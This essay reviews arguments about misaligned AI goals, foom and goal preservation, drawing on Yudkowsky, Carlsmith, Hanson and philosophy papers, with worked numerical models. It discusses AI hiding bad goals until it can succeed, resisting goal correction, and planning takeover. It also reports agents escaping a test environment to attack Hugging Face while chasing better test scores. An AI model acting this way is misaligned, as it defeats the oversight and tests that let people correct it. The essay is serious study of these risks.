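Let x and y be the amounts of two things people need, say manufactured goods and clean air, which draw on the same limited resources, so that x + y = 2. Let W = ln x + ln y be the score for what people really want. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as a quantity grows and falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero, so people always benefit from more of either good but need some of both. The best division is x = y = 1, where W = 0. Now let the AI's utility function U be x alone, because its makers left out clean air. The AI starts from the best division and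 converts y into x.

| Share of y converted | x | y | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| 99% | 1.99 | 0.01 | −3.9 |
| 99.99% | 1.9999 | 0.0001 | −8.5 |

If the AI converts a share m of the air, then W = ln(1 + m) + ln(1 − m) = ln(1 − m²). For small m this is close to −m², so converting the first tenth lowers W by only about a hundredth of a point. Near the end, each tenfold cut in the remaining air lowers W by another 2.3 points, and W has no lowest value. Meanwhile, the AI's own score rises steadily from 1 to almost 2. Its last steps add almost nothing to that score, but it takes them because its goal contains no reason to stop.

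To an outside observer, the AI seems to have turned against people, like the one in the bolt factory, though its goal was x throughout. This impression is strongest if goods are scarce at first, with x = 0.5 and y = 1.5. The AI then raises W from −0.29 to 0 as it increases x to 1, and people have good reason to be pleased with it. After that, it keeps increasing x, and W falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and a robot maximises a function that includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the function will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower one a little further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the function includes.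 They illustrated the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. The total value to the designers rises at first, then levels off and falls, as in the example that starts with scarce goods.

Reaching a minimum isn't always disastrous, and a second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The example with two goods meets these conditions, but small changes to it would violate them. If W were x + y, one good could fully replace the other, and converting all of y into x would cause no loss. If something outside the AI's control kept y from falling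 below 0.5, the loss could not exceed 0.29. The result therefore applies most strongly to things that people can't do without and that nothing protects from the AI.

The theorem also assumes that nobody corrects the robot's function along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a person can keep benefiting by repeatedly updating the function to include the attributes that currently matter most. This requires that the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and doesn't interfere with the updates. A foom would change the world too quickly, and an agent that protects its goals would interfere with the updates.

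*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes tests of whether more capable systems do worse when given a flawed goal. The experimenters built nine flawed reward functions for four simulated environments, including a traffic system, then trained agents on them and scored the agents by the intended rewards. With some of the flawed rewards, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once the model passed a certain capacity, and their score on the intended reward dropped. The flawed reward stayed the same across model sizes, so the abrupt change came from the extra capacity. The agents were small, operated only in simulations, and could not modify themselves.

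### The fragility of value

The model has only two goods, and an engineer might think of both. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, that what people care about has many more parts, and that leaving out just one could make the future worthless. For example, an AI that understood everything about what people enjoy except their dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. An AI that omitted contact with reality might put everyone into a convincing simulation, and one that omitted consciousness might fill the universe with busy machines that felt nothing. He thought more than one kind of error would be this costly, but not every error.

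In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for the argument behind this claim and found the best candidate in an idea known as extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong utility function may agree fairly well with the true one over the outcomes people have encountered, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, where the agreement may break down. If it does, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function would be no better, by the true one, than an outcome picked at random. On this reasoning, pursuing a fixed goal hard enough has much the same result as pursuing a goal that has drifted to a random point. Carlsmith said the argument isn't airtight, since it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cited Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather particular ways of being slightly wrong.

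Carlsmith's main criticism was that the argument has no obvious stopping place. If small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, the differences between one person and another may be fatal too. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience for ever, or with living in a simulation. By Yudkowsky's account, a future built to their taste would be as worthless as one full of paperclips. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, agree about most everyday cases. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might ruin each other's universe. Carlsmith extended the reasoning to a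 person who distrusts their future self because reading a book might change their goals a little.

One reply is that people would come to agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith called this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody had yet defended. Another reply is that people's selfish wants can be satisfied, leaving their more generous goals to decide what happens to the rest of the universe. Carlsmith answered that if this works for people, designers might be able to give an AI wants that can be satisfied too. He expected that a great many people, given such power, would create something far better than a universe full of paperclips, but he thought the question put too much weight on goals. People with different goals live together tolerably because none of them can impose their own on everyone else. The assumption that one agent will take complete control is what makes a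 slight error in its goals so frightening.

Carlsmith warned against taking too much comfort from this. A world of many AIs with alien goals could still leave people with nothing, unless those who care about people hold some real power. A reader who replied to the essay was more optimistic, arguing that ordinary population growth also adds people whose goals differ from ours and reduces our share of the world's power, yet few of us would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion. The reader concluded that any argument for the danger of AI that applies equally to population growth must contain a mistake, but made an exception for AIs that were warlike or formed a coalition against people.

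The model with two goods suggests a partial answer to Carlsmith. Suppose a person gives the goods unequal weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Maximising 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y leads to x = 1.2 and y = 0.8, where W is −0.04. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, W is about −1. Limitless power doesn't make these losses larger, because the person stops converting y once it becomes scarce enough. If the person gave y no weight, the loss would have no such limit. If people mostly differ in how they weigh the same things, one person's ideal world could be quite good by another's standards, while an AI that gave no weight to one of those things would be far more dangerous. Carlsmith's friends who don't mind simulations are a harder case, since they seem to give no weight to something that Yudkowsky considers essential.

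The logarithm made each further unit of x worth less. Without such diminishing returns, a small error in the weights can send all of an agent's effort to the wrong place. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can work towards a final goal with a large reward M, or stay at an intermediate goal that is useful only as a means. The true reward for staying is zero, but a slightly mistaken reward function gives M/20 a step. Reaching the final goal commits the agent to a long wait before its next chance at a reward. If the wait were 1,000 steps, the agent would average about M/1,000 a step by pursuing the final goal, far less than it gets by staying, so it never moves on.

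### The 2025 statement of the view

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Engineers train a modern AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. The book compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because it helped their ancestors eat what kept them alive. People now make sweeteners with no food value. An AI would similarly end up with goals that nobody intended or could have guessed from its training, and its pursuit of them would kill people as a side effect.

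On this view, the AI ends up protecting a goal that nobody gave it, even in a badly worded order, and that goal may take shape only after training. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Soares expected the first AI minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" without any clearly separate goal, whose eventual behaviour would depend on how they resolved their internal conflicts. Yudkowsky argued that this process could lead to almost any goal, because a mind can correct false beliefs when its predictions fail, but having the wrong goals causes no such failure. The view therefore still has the two stages that he described in 2008, with goals that are unsettled at first and fixed later.

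Carlsmith replied that human minds are also messy and resolve their conflicts in unpredictable ways. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people at least start from similar brains and upbringings, while an AI does not. Carlsmith accepted that difference but asked how much similarity is enough. The book's argument depends less on the claim that tiny errors are fatal, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect large ones. Critics who think that training on human examples gives an AI roughly human goals would dispute this. If they are right, the danger again depends on what the remaining errors are, and on whether the AI's goals leave out something that people can't do without.

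## The view that improvement would be gradual enough to catch either failure

Both accounts of the danger assume that people lose the chance to correct an AI before they find out what is wrong with its goals. Hanson thinks people would probably keep that chance, because he expects AI to improve as other technologies have, in many small steps by many different groups. He expects this to leave plenty of time between upgrades for the repeated goal corrections that limited the damage in the earlier models.

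### Small innovations in a large economy

Hanson's main evidence is the history of economic growth. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he wrote that the vast majority of innovations have been small and incremental, and have come from many industries and places. Humans did displace similar species, which he attributed to those species' inability to share innovations well. Since then, he argued, most of the world has gained from even the biggest innovations.

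Robin Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few big jumps account for most of it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he gave two examples of progress that is not lumpy. The most cited papers in an academic field receive a fairly small share of its citations, and this pattern is the same in every field. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but thought it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

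People get less warning if progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large discoveries rather than many small ones. Suppose human-level AI needs a single discovery that could come at any time and takes 200 years on average. There is then about a half per cent chance that it comes next year, and nothing in today's systems would show that it was near. If human-level AI instead needs 100 smaller discoveries, one after another, each taking two years on average, the expected wait is still 200 years. But early and late discoveries partly cancel out, so the typical error in predicting the date falls from 200 years to about 20. People could also see how many of the discoveries they had already made.

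Hanson expects the change to be fast. In *AI Risk, Again*, he wrote that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Some time in the next few centuries, probably because of AI, it may go through a transition lasting roughly a decade and then double every few months or faster. When farming and industry arrived, though, large parts of the world sped up together, and no tiny part exterminated the rest. He thought a decade would give the usual testing of large computer systems plenty of time to reveal bad goals.

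*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to that essay, rejects this use of trends. It argues that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would study what such a bomb does and ignore the history of economic growth. A commenter objected that the critic had offered no other way to estimate how fast AI would improve. The critic replied that there must be simple designs that can plan how to reach almost any outcome, and saw no reason why the path to the first one should be long.

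This disagreement is partly about what intelligence consists of. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson said that it comes mainly from having many tools, none of them fully general. If so, people have to build the tools one by one, and no single discovery is likely to cause a foom. If intelligence comes mainly from a few general methods, one discovery might be enough. Economic history alone can't settle this, because the innovations it records did not design their own successors.

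### What imperfect control costs

Hanson compares controlling AI with controlling organisations. Economists call someone who delegates work a principal and the person who does it an agent. Agency costs are the principal's losses when the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent does. They include rents, the extra benefits that leaders take from their positions at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Hanson argues that large organisations are in effect superintelligences compared with individual people, yet people mostly control them, and competition keeps the rents tolerable.

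He expected AI ventures to be harder to control, since their human owners would be slower and less competent than the AIs and culturally distant from them. Even so, he thought people could tolerate rents two or four times as high and still have "a rich and growing future". *An Outside View of AI Control* describes today's agency costs as mostly waste and comfortable jobs for people who contribute little, so owners pay more but still get what they want.

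A simple model shows what this conclusion depends on. A worker produces output worth 100 at a personal cost of 10. The owner catches 80 per cent of shirkers and refuses to pay them, so a shirker can expect to collect 20 per cent of the wage. Working honestly is worthwhile if the wage minus 10 is at least that much, so the owner has to pay 12.5. The worker's rent, which is the wage minus the cost of the work, is 2.5. If the owner catches only half of shirkers, the wage rises to 20 and the rent to 10. The rent has quadrupled, as in Hanson's pessimistic case, but the owner still keeps 80 of the 100.

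Now suppose a shirker who escapes detection can also steal something worth G. If q is the chance of being caught, the lowest wage that keeps the worker honest is

(10 + (1 − q) × G) / q.

With q back at 0.8 and G at 1,000, the wage needed to keep this worker honest would be 262.5, far more than the work is worth. Courts, police and competitors normally keep G small because they stop anyone from getting away with stealing a whole economy, but they couldn't stop an AI more powerful than everyone else combined. Hanson's claim that agency costs stay tolerable therefore depends on his claim that each venture stays small compared with the world.

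Hanson also said in the interview that the economic literature does not find agency problems to be worse when agents are smarter. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* that economists have rarely modelled agents more intelligent than their principals, and that the models are very brittle. If so, the lack of such a finding is weak evidence. A contributor to *And the AI would have got away with it too if* thought that Hanson had asked whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, when the worry is that at least one powerful AI will be. If each of 1,000 independent AIs has a one in 1,000 chance of turning on its owners, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent. Hanson could accept that figure, because he expected occasional coups and relied on the other AIs to contain the damage.

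### What foom requires in addition

Hanson argued that one AI could escape these limits only if several unusual things happened together. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* responds to him on three of the four conditions in this table.

| What foom requires | Hanson's reason for doubt | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| One small venture finds a decisive innovation and keeps it from its rivals | Projects rarely keep powerful technologies secret for long | A superintelligence could create its own productive economy from scratch |
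| The system coordinates its own enormous internal activity | Coordination is hard, and large organisations have high agency costs | A superintelligence would find this easy |
| The system is a full agent with its own plans and goals | Most software is a tool | A small modification would turn a superintelligent tool into an agent |
| The system behaves well in extensive tests, then pursues very different goals | Owners test and monitor the systems they depend on | – |

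The first two replies assume that the AI is already superintelligent, but a commenter pointed out that it becomes so only after the foom. The critics therefore need another explanation for why its owners would fail to notice and control its early growth.

The conditions may also be less independent than Hanson's argument suggests. In a passage in *What are reasonable AI fears*, he says that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful technologies that stay secret for long are each quite rare. A reader replied that the first two go together, because an ability to improve oneself would be broad and would also lead to fast progress. If each has a 10 per cent chance and they are independent, all three occur together once in 1,000 cases. If the first two always occur together, all three occur once in 100 cases, which is still unlikely.

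### Urgency without foom

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, listed four reasons for urgency that don't depend on foom (very rapid self-improvement) in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. People's property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between humans and AIs, even if many AIs advance together. An AI with the right goals and protection against drift is likely to be more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level AIs lack these protections, safer ones may never catch up. AIs could come to control most of the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by ours. Superintelligent AIs might also change what people believe and want, so people could lose control of their own minds even if they kept all their property.

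Hanson had partly answered the point about property in *An Outside View of AI Control*. Laws that stop AIs from stealing from one another may also protect people who share the same legal system. But the AIs would need a reason to keep people in that system, and Hanson acknowledged that people who don't speed up with the rest of the world face greater risks unless they have faster allies. He estimates that an AI economy might double every month. If people spent two years investigating a problem, today's economy would grow by about 10 per cent in that time, while one that doubled monthly would grow about 17-million-fold. Change that seems gradual to the AIs might leave people no time to correct anything.

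Wei Dai and Hanson also disagreed about whether to wait. Hanson argued that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, so people could save now and spend heavily once they saw signs of trouble. Someone in the discussion guessed that progress on a software project is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. Under that rule, doing in one year what 100 programmers do in ten would take 10^20 programmers. Another participant answered that if a small team could solve the problem with one breakthrough, more teams would mean proportionally more chances of finding it.

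Wei Dai thought talented researchers were in short supply, and that money saved today might not be able to hire them later. He also suspected that the safest approaches require answers to philosophical problems that could take a century to solve, which would make a ten-year warning nearly useless. Hanson doubted that such philosophy would help much. He expected people to do useful work once they could see what the systems were like, and accepted that a few people should keep watch in the meantime. His position is stronger for problems that engineers can solve by examining a working machine.

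### Whether tests would reveal a bad goal

Gradual improvement helps only if a bad goal becomes visible while people can still act. Hanson expected most AIs to do narrow jobs, where the main risk is doing them badly. He thought owners would keep a closer watch on the few that did broad work such as management, investment or law. If one went wrong, it would mostly hurt the people who relied on it. Customers of an AI matchmaker might go on bad dates, and investors in a firm that an AI managed badly might lose money. Those people would have good reason to look for problems, and they would find many.

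Tests would be best at finding faults that appear at random. If a system misbehaves in one of every 1,000 situations, the chance that 10,000 varied tests all miss the fault is about one in 20,000. But if it misbehaves only when it expects to succeed, and no test leads it to expect success, even a million tests would find nothing. Hanson allowed for this possibility in his own description of foom.

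*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals as a case of the familiar problem in which an agent knows more than its principal. This supports Hanson's choice of economic theory but does not establish whether the losses would be small. In the wage model, hiding lowers q, and the rent grows without limit as q approaches zero.

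A misspecified goal can also pass without any deception, as the bolt factory's did after the first upgrade. Gradual improvement would help, because the thin, uninspected bolts appeared before the AI could buy up the region's steel. Early attempts at concealment might also be clumsy enough for people to catch and study. Both cases depend a good deal on whether the failure becomes detectable before the system becomes too powerful to stop.

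A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gave reasons why a company might miss that interval. Developers had no good way to measure the dangerous properties and nothing that would automatically stop a training run when a model acquired them. If a warning stopped a run, managers might resume it. If they paused to work on safety instead, a rival might catch up, or impatient employees might take the key idea elsewhere. Someone replied that firms track their revenue closely and would investigate if unhappy customers began to leave. The commenter answered that an AI planning a takeover would be unlikely to drive customers away beforehand.

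### The evidence from 2026

In *Foom Update*, Hanson treated the AI systems of 2022 as weak evidence about more advanced ones. He noted that they did not improve themselves and that the best system was not much better than the second or third best.

The observation about self-improvement is out of date. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, a commentary from autumn 2026, Anthropic reported that its models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May. In September, the company said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A reader of *Foom Update* had suggested the name "human-assisted FOOM" for people and AI tools speeding up AI progress together, and that describes current practice better than a program rewriting itself alone.

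These figures are compatible with Anthropic's finding that AI research has had no sustained twofold speed-up. Suppose AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, while the rest took as long as before. Research would then go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to take over half the work. At 90 per cent, research would be ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. A steady rise in the share of automated work could therefore bring modest gains for years and very large ones near the end. The calculation is only a guide, because Anthropic's 26 per cent is the share of work that Claude leads, which may differ from the share of time it saves.

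Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI development are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Suppose each gain in AI ability leads to a further gain r times as large. If r is 0.5, an initial gain of 10 per cent leads to another 5, then 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. If r is 0.9, the total is 100. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last and the total has no limit. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* compares the present to a pile of uranium approaching the point where a chain reaction sustains itself. A value of r below 1 today would count against a foom now, but r could rise as AI takes over more of the research, or fall if computing power runs short. *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, says that self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and expresses doubt that anyone knows which.

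Some people who would see an acceleration early are worried. Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki co-wrote a September 2026 paper with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others that took the prospect more seriously than Hanson does. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These forecasts come from people with inside knowledge, but they are weaker evidence than a measured speed-up would be.

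Hanson's observation about competition has held up better. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the lead in AI capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. If one developer had made a decisive secret innovation, it would have pulled away and stayed ahead. But a company's best model may be one it hasn't released, which outsiders can't yet test. For example, OpenAI announced in 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

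In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre and that competition among many players will stop any one AI from running away. His position shows that someone can now accept self-improvement and still reject foom. But his argument assumes that an AI must buy its resources, and the AI in Hanson's description of foom might be able to steal them.

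Hanson's 2023 description of AI is also out of date. He wrote that chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which were broadly capable, self-improving agents with hidden intentions. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped undetected from a supposedly isolated test environment and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is This the Singularity?* says they were trying to get better test scores. The harm was local, as Hanson predicted, and people learned from it. But he had expected such failures to hurt mainly the people involved, and Hugging Face was neither the agents' owner nor a customer relying on them. Outsiders like Hugging Face can't improve a developer's monitoring before they are harmed.

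Companies have also held models back. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Google restricted access to its new Gemini model over safety concerns, according to a Guardian report that Shapira listed in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. OpenAI's decision is good evidence for Hanson's expectation of warnings, because the tests found a concrete problem before release and the company acted on it. The more pessimistic commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* had doubted that a company would give up a release over such a problem.

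The evidence has two gaps. Nobody can count the models that passed their tests by hiding a problem, so we can't tell from a list of warnings what fraction of failures the tests catch. Also, a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, including for AI research. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas, which gives hospitals or courts time to find faults, but a laboratory doesn't have to wait for its newest model to spread before using it to build the next one.

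Hanson advised people to wait and save their resources until they had concrete systems to study and could see serious control problems. AI agents that break out of test environments are such systems, so by his own standard there is now useful work to do on controlling them.

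## Whether a capable agent must keep its goals

Gradual improvement gives people time to correct an AI, but that time is of little use if the AI resists correction. The main reason to expect resistance is that an agent judges any new goal by its present one, and by that standard the new goal nearly always looks worse. Some philosophers object that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Game theory also includes cases where changing a goal is the best way to achieve it. And some writers on AI doubt that advanced systems will have the kind of fixed goal that the argument assumes.

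### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can drop a goal without being instrumentally irrational. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. An agent can be means-rational without being ends-rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a madman who wants a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If he intends to press it, his means fit his end, however bad the end is.

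The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Its defenders want it to cover agents with any final goal, including pointless ones, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that means-rationality is not enough to support goal preservation:

1. An agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has.
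2. Until it drops a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve that goal by dropping it.
3. Once it has dropped the goal, it may stop doing what the goal required, but the goal is no longer its own.
4. There is therefore no time at which dropping the goal makes the agent means-irrational.

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she was never means-irrational, because she worked towards the goal while she had it and stopped only after she had lost it.

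*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* claims only that dropping a goal isn't irrational. It doesn't predict that AIs will drop their goals. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan accepted that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational.

People often have other reasons to hold on to a goal. Gandhi may refuse the pill that would make him want to kill because he believes murder is wrong, and someone else may keep a goal because losing it would make their life worse. Southan replied that defenders of instrumental convergence can't rely on these reasons, because their thesis doesn't assume there are moral facts and should also apply to an AI that has no well-being.

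### Whether foresight gives a reason to keep a goal

The natural reply, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. They agree that an agent is normally irrational if it ensures now that it will lack the means it needs later, as Marian would if she threw away her paint on the first evening. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall fails to turn blue, she no longer wants a blue wall.

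A critic on LessWrong answered that an agent is means-irrational when it fails to take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it then achieves the goal. A traveller who leaves for the airport in good time but misses the plane because of a road accident has not acted irrationally, while one who oversleeps and catches it only because it leaves late has. Marian can see on the first day that the wall won't get painted unless she keeps her goal, so keeping it is one of the necessary means, and she is irrational when she decides not to.

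The critic seems to be right about goals that concern the world. Marian wanted a blue wall, and what she wants tomorrow matters to that goal only because it affects whether she keeps painting. If a neighbour had promised to finish the job, she could have dropped the goal without making a blue wall less likely. The exception that Southan and colleagues make would suit someone whose goal, unlike Marian's, was never to fail at a goal she currently had.

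The same disagreement came up over the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. A commenter suggested counting the times that Ronya is offered cake and doesn't eat it. On Monday night, she can foresee that this will happen once if she drops the goal and never if she keeps it, so she should keep it. Southan answered that the count is zero either way, because when Ronya declines the cake on Tuesday she fails at "the goal" but not at "her goal". An agent might judge the future by its current goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it happens after the agent has dropped that goal.

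Some notation helps to show what such an agent would be like. Let V₀ be the agent's goal at the start, Vₜ its goal at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. A commenter contrasted an agent that maximises the expected value of

Σ V₀(sₜ)

with one that maximises the expected value of

Σ Vₜ(sₜ).

An agent that scores every moment by V₀ has a reason to prevent changes to its goals. An agent that scores each moment by whatever goal it then has would like to switch to something very easy, as the hedonistic agent did in the model by Everitt and colleagues. Southan's suggestion seems to need a further formula,

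Σ V₀(sₜ) × hₜ,

where hₜ is 1 while the agent still has its original goal and 0 afterwards.

An agent built on this formula would behave strangely. Suppose Marian has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the wall if she keeps her goal, and she scores the result once, at the end of the second day. If a blue wall scores 1 and any other wall 0, keeping the goal is worth 0.9 and dropping it is worth 0, so she presses the button. If a blue wall instead scores 0 and any other wall −1, keeping the goal is worth −0.1 and dropping it is still worth 0, so she drops it. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility would make the same choice under both scoring rules, because they differ only by a constant. Ronya is indifferent only because her score counts failures and she is certain to eat the cake. The commenter who wrote out the first two formulas believed that people had tried and so far failed to find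 a satisfying formal description of an agent that doesn't mind changes to its goals.

Another commenter thought the timing problem affects only extremely short-sighted agents. An agent that plans even two steps ahead can see that a new goal might lead it to take a bad second step. The commenter doubted that an agent unable to plan this far could modify itself.

Southan answered that the real disagreement was about what it is to have a goal, not about short-sightedness. Seth Herd, lead author of *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, had raised this in the discussion. He thought Southan and colleagues had in mind a goal without the properties of a desire, which would not be a goal in the ordinary sense. Herd wrote that telling his boss he had the goal of finishing a report, when he had no desire to finish it, would be closer to a lie. Southan agreed that this point needed more work and was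 writing another paper about it. He also said the name "timing problem" came from an earlier version of the argument, before a supervisor's comments showed that timing wasn't the real issue.

The objection still has some force against the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals. A commenter argued more modestly that AIs will probably have preferences that protect themselves, because people do and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs without them. Southan found this plausible and said that the paper "has a narrow target", the attempt to derive goal preservation from instrumental rationality alone. The commenter's argument relies on assumptions about which AIs people will build, so it might not hold for a superintelligence unlike anything we know. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that recent philosophical critiques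 do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden". Someone who expects a self-improving AI to protect its goals then has to give reasons to think it will score the future by V₀.

### When changing a goal serves it

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal may decide to change that goal. Besides the agent that adopts promise-keeping to win over potential partners, Bostrom listed three kinds of cases. An agent might change its goals to please or frustrate others who simply care what those goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as to become an agent motivated by compassion. Finally, it might drop part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes more resources than it is worth.

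Deleting part of a goal to save storage can look alarming from outside. Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and storing the clause about killing uses resources that could make one more clip. It estimates a one in a million chance that the clause will ever affect a decision. If it regards the harm in that event as equal to losing 10,000 clips, the expected loss from deleting the clause is 0.01 clips, so it deletes it. At 100 million clips, the expected loss is 100 clips and it keeps the clause. An AI that underestimated the chance of needing the clause could delete it by mistake, and afterwards it would have no reason to put it back.

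In a footnote, Bostrom added a more exotic case, an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt a goal of helping the others because this would be evidence that they had adopted a goal of helping it. He noted that the agent could get the same result without changing its goals, by acting at every moment as if it had the new one.

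*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a case in which an agent would have reason to change its goals. A gunman with a brain scanner can read your utility function and will shoot you, then destroy everything you value, unless you change it. Pretending won't help, because he reacts to the function itself. Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI would normally change its utility function only if it expected the change to serve the old one better. They add that the AI will usually also have to care how other agents treat it, and those agents will have to be able to observe its utility function at least in part.

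They apply this to blackmail. The following game uses invented numbers. An AI has 5,000 paperclips and cares only about having as many as possible. A blackmailer can threaten to destroy 1,000 of them unless the AI hands over 300. The blackmailer loses the equivalent of 20 clips by preparing the threat and another 50 by carrying it out. Assume that a blackmailer who makes the threat will carry it out if the AI refuses. Beforehand, the AI can add a clause to its utility function that subtracts 2,000 points if it ever gives in to a blackmailer. The blackmailer can read the function before deciding whether to make the threat.

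| | Original function | Function with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score if it pays | 4,700 | 2,700 |
| AI's score if it refuses | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| AI's response to a threat | pays | refuses |
| Blackmailer's result from making a threat | +280 | −70 |
| Blackmailer's choice | threatens | leaves the AI alone |
| Clips the AI has at the end | 4,700 | 5,000 |

We can solve the game by working backward. With its original function, the AI would rather lose 300 clips than 1,000, so the blackmailer knows that a threat will work. With the clause, the AI would rather lose 1,000 clips than pay, so a threat would only cost the blackmailer money. The AI chooses its function before any threat, while it still cares only about clips, so it adds the clause and ends up 300 clips better off. Keeping the original function and planning to refuse wouldn't work, because once threatened the AI would prefer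 to pay, and the blackmailer could see that in the function.

The clause is risky because somebody might threaten the AI anyway, perhaps because they haven't read the clause or don't believe it. The AI would then lose 1,000 clips. Without the clause it would lose 300 for certain, so the change is worthwhile only if the probability of such a threat is below 0.3. Miller and colleagues also pointed out that blackmail is hard to define. A rule against giving in to threats has to distinguish a blackmailer from someone who insists on 80 dollars when two people are splitting 100, and from a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

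Which change is useful can also depend on details of the situation, as another of their examples shows. An AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will raid the surrounding fields. If the AI had made itself unable to lie, it would announce a strong castle, so its silence would reveal a weak one, and it would lose the castle half the time. If everyone knew the AI could lie, its fields would be raided every time. Suppose the AI loses 100 points if the castle is destroyed and 30 if the fields are raided. It would then lose 50 points on average if it were honest and 30 if it could lie. If a raid loses it 60 points instead, the AI should make itself honest.

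Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip-making AI that expects to meet hostile agents and changes its utility function so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal because the universe ends up with more paperclips than it otherwise would have.

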